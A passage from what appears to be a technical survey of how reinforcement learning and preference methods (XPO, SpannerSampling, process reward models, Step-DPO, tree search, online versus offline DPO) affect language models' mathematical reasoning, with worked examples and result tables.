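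To conclude that the starting model must overtake the trained one given enough attempts, Liu must also assume that the hardest problems can be solved only with strategies whose average success is below the starting model's. Without this assumption, training may still make some problems harder to solve, but the pass@k curves need not cross.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so its relevance depends on whether they hold for real models. The least realistic assumption is that the model uses the same mix of strategies on every problem, since a language model can choose a strategy after reading the problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model that learned to do this with forward and backward reasoning, with no apparent sacrifice. Liu also proves that if each problem had its own separate policy and training followed the exact gradient, no problem would become harder.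 A real network lies somewhere between using one mix for all problems and having a separate policy for each.

The preprint's assumptions are also inconsistent. Exclusive specialisation requires each strategy to have a success rate of exactly zero outside its speciality, but the proof appendix assumes that every strategy has some success on every problem. Liu gives a second version of the theorem that allows small success rates outside each speciality. Given these limits, Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is much broader than the theorem establishes.

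### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

Xie and colleagues propose Exploratory Preference Optimization, or XPO, as a form of deliberate exploration. In each round, the current model writes one response $y_i$ and the reference model writes another, $\tilde y_i$. A judge labels the better one, and the pair joins the data. XPO then chooses the policy that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l)\big)$$

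The first sum is the exploration bonus, with its strength set by α, and the second is the ordinary DPO loss. The bonus rewards a policy for giving less probability to responses that the reference model already generates, which leaves more for other responses. The DPO loss limits this effect because the policy must still fit the preferences seen so far.

The method follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if the most favourable view that fits the data were true. Doing so earns a high reward if that view is right and produces new data that correct it if it is wrong.

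In the two-response example, both available policies have the same DPO loss after one pair of mediocre responses, but the bonus favours the one that rarely gives the mediocre response. At β = 0.01, this policy gives the good response almost every time, so the judge sees it in the next round, whereas online DPO might need more than 100,000 rounds.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within δ of the best policy after a number of rounds of the order of

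$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\ln|\Pi|}{\delta^2}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the range of the rewards. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the method can choose from. The coverability coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well a single sampling distribution, chosen as favourably as possible, could cover the responses of all these policies. Unlike the coverage constants in earlier theorems, it doesn't depend on the starting model. For policies that mix A, B and C, it is at most 3, because sampling each strategy a third of the time covers all of them. Under the starting model, the corresponding figure is 10,000.

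The coefficient can be much larger for written mathematics. If there were a million unfamiliar arguments and a separate policy that favoured each one, the coefficient would be at least a million, and XPO might have to try the arguments one by one. The bonus steers the model away from familiar responses but doesn't identify which unfamiliar ones are promising. XPO can narrow the search only if trying one response also provides information about others.

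The guarantee also assumes that the method finds the exact minimum in every round. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the objective non-convex, so gradient descent may settle on a worse solution. They expect this difficulty to increase as β becomes smaller, and the bonus matters most when β is small.

In a small experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds on general prompts, with a learned preference model as the judge. They compared the result with iterative DPO, which used the same setup without the bonus.

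| Model | GSM8K (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected (chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.5% | 9.1% |
| DPO, round 1 | 77.8% | 23.3% |
| DPO, round 2 | 72.1% | 23.7% |
| DPO, round 3 | 72.9% | 27.3% |
| XPO, round 1 | 76.6% | 22.1% |
| XPO, round 2 | 75.5% | 24.7% |
| XPO, round 3 | 76.0% | 29.4% |

XPO finished three points ahead of DPO on GSM8K, mostly because it avoided DPO's later decline. XPO's own score was highest after the first round. On chat, its two-point lead is smaller than the three to four points of variation that Xie and colleagues report between training runs with different random seeds. A different team's model, trained on the best and worst of eight responses instead of two, reached 78.6% on GSM8K without an exploration bonus, though it used four times as many generated responses.

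The experiment also departed from the algorithm described above. Both responses in each pair came from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn can lead to poor exploration, and α was zero in the last round. The results therefore provide little evidence about the theorem and none about new mathematical strategies. The conference version of *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as theoretical, and its abstract no longer claims better empirical performance.

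### What the starting model must already contain

A bonus can reduce the number of judgements a method needs, but it may not reduce the number of responses the model has to write. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count judgements and responses separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They measure coverage by the same largest ratio as Song and colleagues, but only for the best KL-regularised policy. In the running example, this ratio is 460 at β = 0.1 and 8,800 at β = 0.05, in both cases because of C.

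XPO shows that a method can need few judgements even when coverage is poor, but Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, poor coverage still requires a long search. In their proof, one good response is hidden among many, and the learner knows a response's features only after sampling it. The learner can either try a very large number of policies until one happens to favour the hidden response, or keep sampling from the starting model until that response appears, which takes about as many samples as the coverage ratio. A method can avoid both only by asking for judgements on a substantial fraction of all possible responses.

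Like Kim and colleagues' theorem, the result concerns linear softmax policies, which roughly correspond to training only the last layer of a network. A full network might generalise in ways that make the hidden response easier to find, but the result shows that no exploration method can guarantee this.

Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that achieves the lowest possible cost up to polynomial factors. It works in two phases:

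1. The starting model writes many responses, and the algorithm asks for rewards only when a pair differs in a way that earlier pairs did not cover.
2. The algorithm fits a reward model to these results. It then draws further candidates from the starting model and accepts those with high predicted rewards more often, ignoring predictions about features that the first phase did not cover. It adds their true rewards to the data and refits the reward model.

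In the running example, the algorithm would still need thousands of samples to come across C. But it would soon stop requesting feedback on A and B, and C's unfamiliar features would prompt a new request. This saves a lot of work if a person or a slow proof checker has to judge every solution. It saves much less if a program can compare the final answer with a known one, because most of the work is then in generating the solutions.

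SpannerSampling explores by filtering responses from the starting model, so it can sample from distributions that the network itself could not represent. According to Foster and colleagues, this extra computation is essential. They prove that a method that explores only with policies of the kind it trains cannot be efficient in both judgements and computing time, even when the starting model has good coverage. This result applies to XPO and similar changes to the training objective.

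Learning can take far fewer attempts if the method explores one step at a time. Under an additional assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. Their algorithm can return to a partial response and continue it in different ways. In the earlier example, the starting model would complete a proof with four one-in-a-thousand steps about once in a trillion attempts. If the learner could recognise each correct step and continue from there, it would need about 4,000 attempts in total.

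## The view that judging single steps makes the search feasible

A solution can be almost impossible to sample as a whole even if none of its steps is unusual. Supporters of process supervision (feedback on single steps) argue that a model can find such a solution by searching for one step at a time. The step-by-step algorithm of Foster and colleagues reduces the search in the same way, but a learner still needs a way to tell which steps are right. In mathematics, that judgement can come from people, sampled continuations or a proof checker.

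### The arithmetic of a step-by-step search

Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model finds each correct step with probability 0.3. It writes the whole solution correctly with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about once in 170,000 attempts. If a perfect judge checks every step, the model can discard a wrong step and try again from the same point. Each step then takes 3.3 attempts on average, so the whole solution takes about 33. For $H$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, judging single steps reduces the expected number of attempts from $(1/p)^H$ complete solutions to $H/p$ single steps.

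The judge doesn't have to be perfect. The following table assumes that the judge accepts every correct step and some wrong ones, that any wrong step makes the solution wrong, and that checking the final answer detects wrong solutions.

| Share of wrong steps accepted | Finished solutions that are correct | Average number of steps written per correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33 |
| 10% | 12% | 220 |
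| 20% | 2.2% | 1,050 |
| 50% | 0.04% | 35,000 |
| 100% (no judge) | 0.0006% | 1.7 million |

The argument assumes that the model samples the needed step at all. If one of the ten steps has a one-in-a-million chance, the search needs about a million attempts at that step, even with a perfect judge. In the running example, the model uses strategy C once in 10,000 attempts. If C is rare because it combines four ordinary choices, each with a 10% chance, a step-by-step search needs about 40 attempts. It still needs about 10,000 if C is rare because of a single unusual opening.

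The argument also depends on being able to judge a step before seeing the rest of the solution. Correctness is easier to judge than usefulness, and a correct step may not help solve the problem. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that typical reward models can overlook what a partial solution will lead to. If the opening steps of strategies B and C are both correct, judging correctness alone gives no reason to prefer C.

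### Step labels from people

The best-known human step labels come from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label the steps in solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. Labellers stopped at the first negative step. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

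Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than with an outcome reward model or with taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%. In a smaller experiment, they trained reward models on the same solutions with different kinds of labels, and step labels again worked best.

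These results show that step labels help a judge recognise good solutions. They don't test a step-by-step search, because the judge ranked finished solutions and the model that wrote them received no further training. The judge often picked out correct solutions to problems that the model solved only a few per cent of the time. But a model that solves a problem 2% of the time would already have written about 37 correct solutions in 1,860 attempts.

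An early phase of the labelling was closer to a search. Labellers rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there was none. The solution often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress, so correct steps alone were not enough to guide the search to an answer.

### Step labels from sampled completions

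Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a second model, the completer, which finishes the solution several times from a given step. A program then compares the resulting answers with the known one. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

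If three of eight completions from a step are correct, the step's soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is 1. An exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 9% to 76%, so eight completions are barely enough to tell a poor step from a good one. Hard labels can also be wrong because a completer sometimes reaches the right answer after a wrong step, by luck or by correcting the mistake. If this happens 10% of the time, a wrong step has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1 after four completions and a 57% chance after eight.

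This may explain why more completions made the hard labels worse. Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions and less accurate with more, while the soft labels kept improving. The team still trained on hard labels because they were simpler to implement, and found that the reward model worked about equally well with either kind.

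The choice between hard and soft labels matters more for finding better strategies. An opening step of strategy B, which succeeds half the time, would get a hard label of 1 in 99.6% of cases, and C's opening step would always get a 1. Only the soft labels, which average 0.5 for B and 1 for C, show that C is better.

Sampling also tends to label correct steps early in a hard solution as wrong, because the completer has to finish the rest. The next table covers a correct step in the ten-step example, labeled using eight completions. It assumes that the completer is no better than the model and cannot recover from a wrong step.

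| Steps still needed | Chance that one completion succeeds | Chance of a hard label of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 94% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 0.016% |

A correct first step would almost always look like a mistake, so sampled labels are least reliable on the problems where judging steps would save the most attempts. The search in 33 attempts needs a judge that can recognise such a step without finishing the solution. Wang and colleagues similarly found that sampled labels became markedly worse when they removed the tested questions from the completer's training data. They infer that a completer works better if it has already learned the questions.

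Formal tools can label a step without finishing the solution. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step into a separate logical inference and checks it with Z3, an automatic logic solver. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels derived from Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to train a judge of steps written in ordinary mathematical prose. These labels don't depend on a completer's ability, but a valid inference may not help solve the problem.

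Wang and colleagues also used their step judge as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their version of PPO gives a reward after every step instead of the usual single reward at the end of a solution. The table shows accuracy when the model always chooses the most probable token.

| Training | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | Llama-2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example solutions | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
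| Then fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| Then PPO with outcome rewards | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Then PPO with step rewards | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards gave the best result in every column, beating outcome rewards by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Both kinds of reward came from learned models, so the experiment doesn't compare step rewards with a direct check of the answer. Learned step judges can also be biased and open to reward hacking, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out.

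The reward model in this experiment stayed fixed while the policy changed, and it became less useful. Before reinforcement learning, choosing its highest-rated solution from 256 by Mistral-7B solved 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for choosing the most common answer. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 41.1% and 42.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. Stored step labels can therefore go out of date, much as stored preference pairs do.

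### Preference pairs for single steps

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, applied DPO's loss to single steps. Each example contains a problem $x$, a correct opening $s_{<k}$, a correct next step $s_w$ and an incorrect one $s_l$. The loss for one example is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)$$

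The team built about 10,000 examples in three stages:

1. The reference model solves problems with known answers, and the team keeps the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
2. People or GPT-4 read each of these solutions up to the first wrong step, which becomes $s_l$.
3. The reference model writes several new continuations from the last correct step. The team keeps those that reach the right answer and takes the first step of one of them as $s_w$. People or GPT-4 can then remove steps that are wrong despite leading to the right answer.

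Step-DPO assigns credit more precisely than a comparison of whole solutions. Two separately written solutions usually differ from the start, so ordinary DPO can lower the probability of correct early steps because a mistake follows later. Step-DPO uses the opening only as context and changes the relative probability of the two next steps.

The following table shows accuracy on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, starting from models that the team had already fine-tuned on mathematical solutions.

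| Model | Before | DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% | 64.7% |

Each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so Step-DPO's 1.6-point lead over DPO on the larger model is more convincing than its 0.8-point lead on the smaller one. Doubling the number of pairs raised accuracy only slightly. On AIME 2024, the larger model, which has 72 billion parameters, solved three of the 30 problems after Step-DPO, up from one, but another version of Qwen2-72B fell from five to four.

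The stored pairs also tend to contain steps that the model can already use. In the ten-step example, suppose the first error comes at step five. A continuation must then get six steps right, which happens 0.07% of the time, so 16 continuations have only a 1.2% chance of including a correct one. The team would usually find no preferred step for that error.

Lai and colleagues report one test in which a stronger model supplied the missing steps. Qwen2-7B scored 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the corrections, compared with 55.8% when it wrote its own. They attribute the lower score to GPT-4's steps being so improbable under the reference model that it is hard to make them more likely through training. The difference is within the sampling error, though, and fine-tuning on a teacher's complete solutions has produced much larger gains elsewhere.

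*CPL* (2024) objects that methods based on the first wrong step explore too little of the space of possible reasoning. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the training signal to every step of a solution, using rewards from a process reward model. Another response is to compare many possible next steps in a search tree. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this as a common way to estimate step quality.

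### Preference learning from tree search

Monte Carlo tree search explores many partial solutions and spends more effort on those that look promising. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, used it to collect step pairs from the current model. Each node of the tree is a partial solution, and each branch adds one step. The search repeats three operations:

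1. **Selection.** From a partial solution $s$, the search follows the step $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated value of the step, $p$ its length-adjusted probability under the model, $N$ the number of visits so far, $s'$ the partial solution after the step, and $c$ the strength of exploration.

2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the tree, the model writes candidates for the next step and continues until a solution ends. The score adds the correctness of the answer (1, −1, or 0 for an unfinished solution) to the model's own confidence that the reasoning is on the right track.
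3. **Backup.** The search passes the result back along the path and updates the values and visit counts.

At each depth, the steps with the highest and lowest values form a preference pair. The model trains on the pairs with a version of DPO that allows for noisy labels. For example, if the search visited the preferred step three times as often as the other, the loss uses a 25% probability that the label is wrong. The updated model then builds new trees.

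For mathematics, the search used five candidates for the first step, three for each later step and a maximum depth of four. Suppose that a problem needs four steps, that each candidate has a 0.3 probability of being correct, and that the search always follows a correct step when it finds one. After sampling 14 steps, it would have a 24% chance of reaching a correct solution. Using the same 14 steps to write ordinary solutions, without searching, would give a 2.8% chance.

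The search is much less useful for an unfamiliar step. The candidates come from the model itself, so a step with a 1% probability would appear among the first five only 4.9% of the time. Even if it did appear, its exploration bonus would start at one thirtieth of the bonus for a 30% step, because the formula scales the bonus by the model's probability for the step.

The model was also poor at judging its own mathematics. When the self-evaluation prompt left out the known answer, the model's confidence separated correct from incorrect MATH solutions no better than chance, scoring 48.1 on a scale where 50 is chance. The score rose to 76.6 when the prompt included the answer. This model therefore could not have supplied the judgement of single steps that the search requires on new problems without known answers.

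Xie, Goyal and colleagues support fresh sampling with a theorem about a prompt that has one optimal response and $n$ worse ones. Their Theorem 3.1 supposes that training always samples from the same fixed distribution. This distribution produces some bad response with a probability of at most ε per draw, while the model at some point in training gives it a probability of at least $c$. After $M$ pairs, with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon M$, there is a policy that fits all the pairs perfectly but gives the optimal response a probability of at most $1-c$. The proof has three parts:

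1. DPO's loss on a pair can reach zero if the dispreferred response becomes impossible.
2. If the bad response appears in no pair, nothing in the loss lowers its probability. The chance of this is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)^M$, which is at least $1-2\varepsilon M$.
3. The probabilities add up to one, so at most $1-c$ remains for the optimal response.

With ε = 0.0001, $M$ = 1,000 and $c$ = 0.9, such a policy exists with at least 80% probability. Like the failure result of Song and colleagues, the theorem describes a possible outcome of offline training, which may not be the usual one. It also concerns a bad response that the data don't rule out, rather than a good strategy missing from the data.

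A second theorem states that training on fresh samples reaches the optimal response after slightly more than $n$ rounds, because each round permanently eliminates one bad response. For written solutions, $n$, the number of bad responses, is extremely large. If a solution had only ten steps with ten options each, and one combination were right, $n$ would be almost ten billion. Neither theorem involves steps or trees, so they support training on fresh samples but not step-level search.

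The experiments on mathematics gave little support for either feature. The team started from Mistral-7B after fine-tuning and compared these versions:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 75.9% | 28.9% |
| Step pairs from trees built by the starting model | 79.9% | 31.9% |
| Whole-solution pairs from the current model | 79.7% | 32.9% |
| Step pairs from trees built by the current model | 80.7% | 32.2% |
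| The same, with reference solutions added to the search | 81.8% | 34.7% |

On MATH, the three versions without reference solutions scored within one point of each other, and whole-solution pairs did best. Fresh tree search had a clearer advantage on a set of hard science questions, scoring 76.4% compared with 70.8% for trees from the starting model. Xie, Goyal and colleagues suggest that offline data are enough in mathematics because fine-tuning had already prepared the model well for these problems.

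The reference solutions made the largest difference on MATH, adding 2.5 points. They raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%, but they also gave the model correct steps that it might not have written itself, so the gain could have come from better judgement, new steps or both. Drawing many solutions from a model and taking the most common answer also raised accuracy on MATH above 35%, compared with roughly 32% for a single answer from the trained model. The starting model could therefore probably already produce much of what training added.

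### Why stored step pairs keep the coverage limit

These methods differ in whether the current model writes the steps it learns from.

| Method | Who writes the steps | Who judges them | Fresh samples from the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd with PPO | Current model | Reward model fitted to stored labels | Yes |
| Step-DPO | Reference model | People or GPT-4, and an answer check | No |
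| Tree search, offline | Starting model | Answer check and self-evaluation | No |
| Tree search, online | Current model | Answer check and self-evaluation | Yes |

Training on stored step pairs can still make a model much more likely to reach solutions it would almost never have sampled. *GPO* (2025) proves that a form of step-level DPO, with both steps drawn from the reference model, amounts to reweighting that model's own steps. As in the KL-regularised optimum, the best policy weights each step's reference probability by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the step is than the reference model's average step at that point. If a correct step is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the probability of a correct step rises from 30% to 76%. If training achieved this at all ten steps of a solution, the chance of completing it would rise from one in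 170,000 to about one in 16. The solution would be new in practice, although the model could already produce each of its steps.

Under the same formula, reweighting can estimate a step's advantage only from samples of that step, so it cannot do so for a step that appears in no pair. As with whole solutions, the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two steps in a pair. If one of the ten steps had a probability of one in a million and training left it unchanged, the complete solution would still have a probability below one in ten million, even with the improvement at the other nine.

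Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, also give reason to doubt that more detailed labels can make up for missing data. They compare learning from stored solutions with a reward for every step and with only a total reward. If the data cover the better policies well enough, the second is no harder than the first, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. They measure coverage by the largest value of

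$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{data}}(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that the better policy reaches situation $s$ and takes step $a$ there, and $d^{\mathrm{data}}$ is the same for the policy that produced the data.

In a board game, many sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so this ratio can be exponentially smaller than the ratio for whole games. A language model's situation is normally the entire text so far, and only one sequence of steps leads to it. The ratio at the last step therefore equals the ratio for the whole solution. In the ten-step example, it is about 170,000, whether the labels describe steps or final answers.

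The 33-attempt search avoids this factor because the model resamples from a correct partial solution. Step-DPO does this once for each stored error, before training starts. When training improves the early steps, the model reaches partial solutions that no stored pair contains, and Step-DPO does not sample new continuations from them.

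## Does on-policy training beat stored preferences in mathematics, and why?

In theory, fresh samples let each update build on the last, but we can't tell from the theorems how large the benefit is in mathematics or how fresh the samples must be. In controlled comparisons, models trained on their recent solutions, even ones up to a hundred updates old, become more accurate than models trained on stored solutions. The cause is less certain, because the studies that tested explanations mostly used chat or summarization tasks.

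### How often the samples need refreshing

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often training refreshes the sampler, the copy of the model that writes the solutions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 260,000 mathematics problems from the NuminaMath collection, all with known answers. The sampler wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program compared their answers with the known one. DPO then trained the model on one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, chosen at random.

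In the offline run, the starting model wrote all the solutions. In the other runs, the team copied the current model into the sampler after every 100 updates, every 10 updates or every update. The table shows average accuracy over 50 solutions per problem. AMC 2023 is a set of problems from an American school competition.

| Training | Sampler refreshed | 500 MATH problems | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
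|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | Not applicable | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | After every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | After every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO improved the model about half as much as online DPO did: 6.3 versus 11.3 points on the MATH problems, 2.5 versus 5.7 on NuminaMath and 5.1 versus 9.2 on AMC. Both runs used the same loss and answer checker, and in both the model learned only from its own solutions. The gap therefore can't come from unfamiliar data or worse labels.

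Refreshing the sampler every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. GRPO and online DPO scored within a point of each other on all three tests, so the choice between these two losses mattered less than whether the data were renewed at all. Similarly, DPO-VP matched on-policy methods with only six rounds of new solutions.

The comparison has two weaknesses besides its reliance on a single starting model. First, the reported error estimates come from repeatedly sampling one trained model, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the team repeated the training. Second, part of the online lead could come from a looser KL penalty. In some online runs, the team replaced the reference model whenever it refreshed the sampler, which lets a model drift further than a fixed reference does. When the team kept the reference fixed in online DPO, the solutions sometimes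 collapsed to a very short length and the reward fell.

Fresh sampling seems to have avoided a known fault of DPO, which is that training can make the preferred solutions less probable. In the online and semi-online runs, their probability did not fall much, and an extra term that rewards it did not help.

But the model's output also became less varied. The entropy of its next-token probabilities fell sharply in every run with a refreshed sampler, and adding an entropy bonus to the objective did not reliably prevent this. Measured entropy did not fall in the offline run, but the team measured it on solutions by the unchanged starting model, which would not have shown a fall. Lower entropy makes rare strategies less likely to appear in later samples. The gain in accuracy could therefore come from more frequent use of strategies the model already had.

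### The same gap without preference pairs

An older experiment with a simpler method found an advantage for fresh samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report introducing GRPO, tested rejection sampling, in which the model writes solutions, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. The starting model writes all the solutions in the offline version, while the current model writes them in the online version.

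DeepSeek compared offline rejection sampling, which trains on solutions from the starting model, with an online version that uses solutions from the current model. In tests of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and MATH, the two performed about equally early in training, but the online version was clearly ahead later. DeepSeek attributes this to the current model hardly differing from the starting model at first, so that both write similar solutions until further training increases the difference. The same pattern would also be expected if each update improved the next samples. Unlike DPO, rejection sampling does not train the model to make incorrect solutions less likely, so faults in DPO's loss cannot explain the gap.

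GRPO did better than online rejection sampling. DeepSeek attributes this to GRPO giving solutions different weights, whereas rejection sampling weights all correct solutions equally and ignores incorrect ones. But GRPO also used a learned reward model, while rejection sampling used an answer check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of learning from incorrect solutions.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

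A model's mistakes can be useful even as stored data, if training uses them well. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on this data, then had those models write their own solutions. They measured the value of these solutions by how many more synthetic problems ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same accuracy as training that used them.

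Training on the model's own correct solutions had the same effect as doubling the number of problems. Part of the benefit came from having up to four solutions per problem instead of one, but even with one per problem, training on the model's own solutions beat training on those from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini by more than a percentage point. Setlur and colleagues found that the original pre-trained model gave the self-written solutions a higher probability, and they argue that such solutions are easier to learn without memorising them. The model that wrote these solutions had already learned from the stronger models, so the result is consistent with the success of distillation.

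Adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. Solutions with wrong or irrelevant steps can still pass a check of the final answer, and the model learns those steps too. When Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into solutions that still reached the right answer, the model trained on those solutions performed worse than the model that had written them.

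Incorrect solutions can help to correct this, but ordinary DPO on pairs of whole solutions did not improve on fine-tuning, even after the team adjusted β. A different way of building the pairs worked much better:

1. The fine-tuned model writes eight incorrect solutions to a problem.
2. It continues each one several times from the end of every step. A step's value is the chance that at least one of five continuations reaches the right answer.
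3. The team finds the first step with the lowest value and cuts the solution off after it.
4. DPO trains on a complete correct solution as the preferred response and the shortened incorrect one as the dispreferred response.

Suppose a single continuation succeeds 40% of the time after the first step, 38% after the second, and never after the third or fourth. The values are then 92%, 91%, 0% and 0%, and the dispreferred response ends with the third step. Training no longer penalises what the model wrote after the solution had failed.

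This method was as effective as training on eight times as many synthetic problems. The gain in accuracy is smaller than that figure suggests, because adding problems helps only a little. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate falls roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. Eight times as many problems would therefore cut the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and about 10% on MATH, where an error rate of 60% would fall to 54%. The eightfold figure also leaves out the compute needed to generate all the continuations used to value the steps.

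Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on step pairs is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. The proof requires the two responses in each pair to share an opening and differ in the next step. In practice, the preferred response is a complete solution that may have a different opening, so the theorem supports the method only loosely.

The fine-tuned model wrote all these mistakes before DPO began, so the training was offline. How a team builds its pairs can therefore matter a great deal, even if the pairs stay fixed during training. The experiment doesn't measure how much more the model would have gained from new mistakes generated during training.

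### Coverage, quality and order

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic search for the cause of the gap. The experiments used four preference datasets: summaries, helpful conversations, harmless conversations and side-by-side comparisons of chatbots. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the margin between two responses towards a fixed target.

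An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the stored pairs in place of human judges. The offline policy trained directly on those pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled fresh samples from the current policy, so both methods had the same information about preferences. Online training still achieved higher win rates at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, and higher peak win rates on all four collections, even though only the offline method had its training settings tuned.

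To test coverage, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. In the original order, this training reproduces the online run. When the same pairs were put in random order, it did little better than ordinary offline training, except possibly in the chatbot comparisons, so coverage alone could not explain the gap between online and offline training. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding that solutions up to a hundred updates old were fresh enough in mathematics.

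The running example suggests why the order of the pairs could matter. Late in training, most of the useful pairs compare successful with failed uses of strategy B. Shuffling moves many of these pairs to the start of training, when the model still mostly uses A. It also moves comparisons between A and B to the end, when the model has little left to learn from them.

Better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues took both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. The model trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting policy. Pairs worked better if at least one response came from the starting policy. This suggests that good preferred responses are not enough for offline training, at least when they differ greatly from what the model currently writes.

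Tang and colleagues also asked whether offline policies write worse responses because they are worse at recognizing which of two responses is better. The learned preference model classified pairs more accurately than the policies did. But the offline policies ordered 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly and still wrote worse responses than the online policies, which ordered about half correctly, or slightly fewer. A good fit to stored pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to write better answers.

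How well coverage explained the advantage of online training depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of three collections. But training on the shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training, so coverage was a good explanation with this loss.

A plausible reason is that a good response is worth imitating at any stage of training, whereas suppressing a bad one is useful only to the extent that the model currently writes it. If the model hardly ever does, the update prevents almost no mistakes and may disturb other responses. This explanation also fits the advantage of online rejection sampling in *DeepSeekMath*, where the model imitates only correct solutions and fresh sampling gives it different ones.

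As Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data narrowed on two of three collections. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. The order of the data may therefore matter less for larger models, and its coverage more.

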